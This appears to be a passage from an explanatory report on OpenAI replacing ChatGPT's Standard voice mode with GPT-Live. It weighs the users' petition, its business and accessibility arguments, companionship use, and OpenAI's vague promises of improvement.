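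Public comments are a poor guide to how common each use is, because the petition's organiser asks supporters to write about work, product features and accessibility. The organiser asks them not to focus on ChatGPT as a partner or only companion, or on being unable to cope without a particular voice, and not to use threats of self-harm to persuade OpenAI. OpenAI has raised concerns about emotional reliance, and the organiser says such messages could turn the discussion towards safety.

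This is sensible campaign advice, and it may spare some people from describing a crisis in public. But because of it, comments on the petition will probably understate companionship. SEXTECHGUIDE's interviews may overstate it, because the site regularly covers AI relationships.

The organiser is also preparing for an argument that OpenAI has not made in this case. OpenAI's published safety tests for GPT-Live would give that argument little support, because they did not include Standard. At the July launch, the company said it was not presenting GPT-Live as an AI companion, but people can still use it as one.

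The petition's business argument is that some members of the Reddit group choose or recommend AI products for their employers, so OpenAI could lose employers' contracts as well as personal subscriptions. This is possible, but the petition gives no figures for contracts at risk or subscriptions cancelled.

The accessibility argument is more serious but fairly general. The petition mentions consistent pacing and a familiar interface but doesn't describe a particular barrier, although it encourages supporters to describe theirs. OpenAI already has settings that could help some people who find buttons difficult. "Start with Voice" begins a call when ChatGPT opens to a new or empty chat, and another setting does the same in Apple CarPlay. Neither would help someone whom Live interrupts mid-sentence.

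### People who like Live or accept the change

Willison, who had mostly given up on the old voice mode, called GPT-Live "very impressive" after using a preview for a few weeks. Atty Eleti, who leads the voice product at OpenAI, told reporters about having 30- to 40-minute conversations with it on walks. An employee's praise is weak evidence, but OpenAI's testers also preferred GPT-Live to Advanced by a wide margin.

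Many protesters do not object to Live itself. The main petition says that Standard and Live "should coexist" and does not ask OpenAI to stop developing GPT-Live. Another objection is to the timing, as when the Reddit user Romanticwritergrl complained to SEXTECHGUIDE of being left with Live "before live even works right". Someone with that objection might accept the removal once Live has improved, but Anna and Luna might not, because they want a particular sound.

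People who don't mind the change have little reason to post about it, so the angry posts and the small number of messages welcoming the end of Standard don't show what share of users object.

### OpenAI's promises and its response so far

OpenAI says it will work on giving fuller answers, carrying context between conversations and adapting to users' preferences, Sunny K S reported. McNeal described a broader plan to bring the features of Advanced and Standard to GPT-Live. Taken literally, that plan would include reading a text model's answer aloud without rewording it, which would satisfy many people who use Standard for work.

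OpenAI's promises are too vague for users to plan around. "Fuller" could mean two extra sentences or the whole written answer, and neither Sunny K S nor EconoTimes reported a date for any of the three improvements. Better personalisation might let people keep a slower pace or turn off listening sounds permanently, but OpenAI has not promised to restore the old Cove voice or to make Live wait when asked. OpenAI's release notes for the October update to GPT-Live mention no change to depth or memory.

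OpenAI has a commercial reason to improve GPT-Live's short answers and poor recall. It plans to unveil a portable smart speaker without a screen by the end of 2026 and start selling it in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited by *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. The speaker will rely on GPT-Live and reportedly learn about its owner over time. Owners won't be able to check a screen for details the spoken answer left out, so both problems would matter more there than in the ChatGPT app.

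SEXTECHGUIDE asked OpenAI why it was removing Standard and whether it would cancel the plan. OpenAI had not replied when the article appeared on 7 December, four days before the cut-off. In 2025, though, OpenAI announced its reversal only on the last day.
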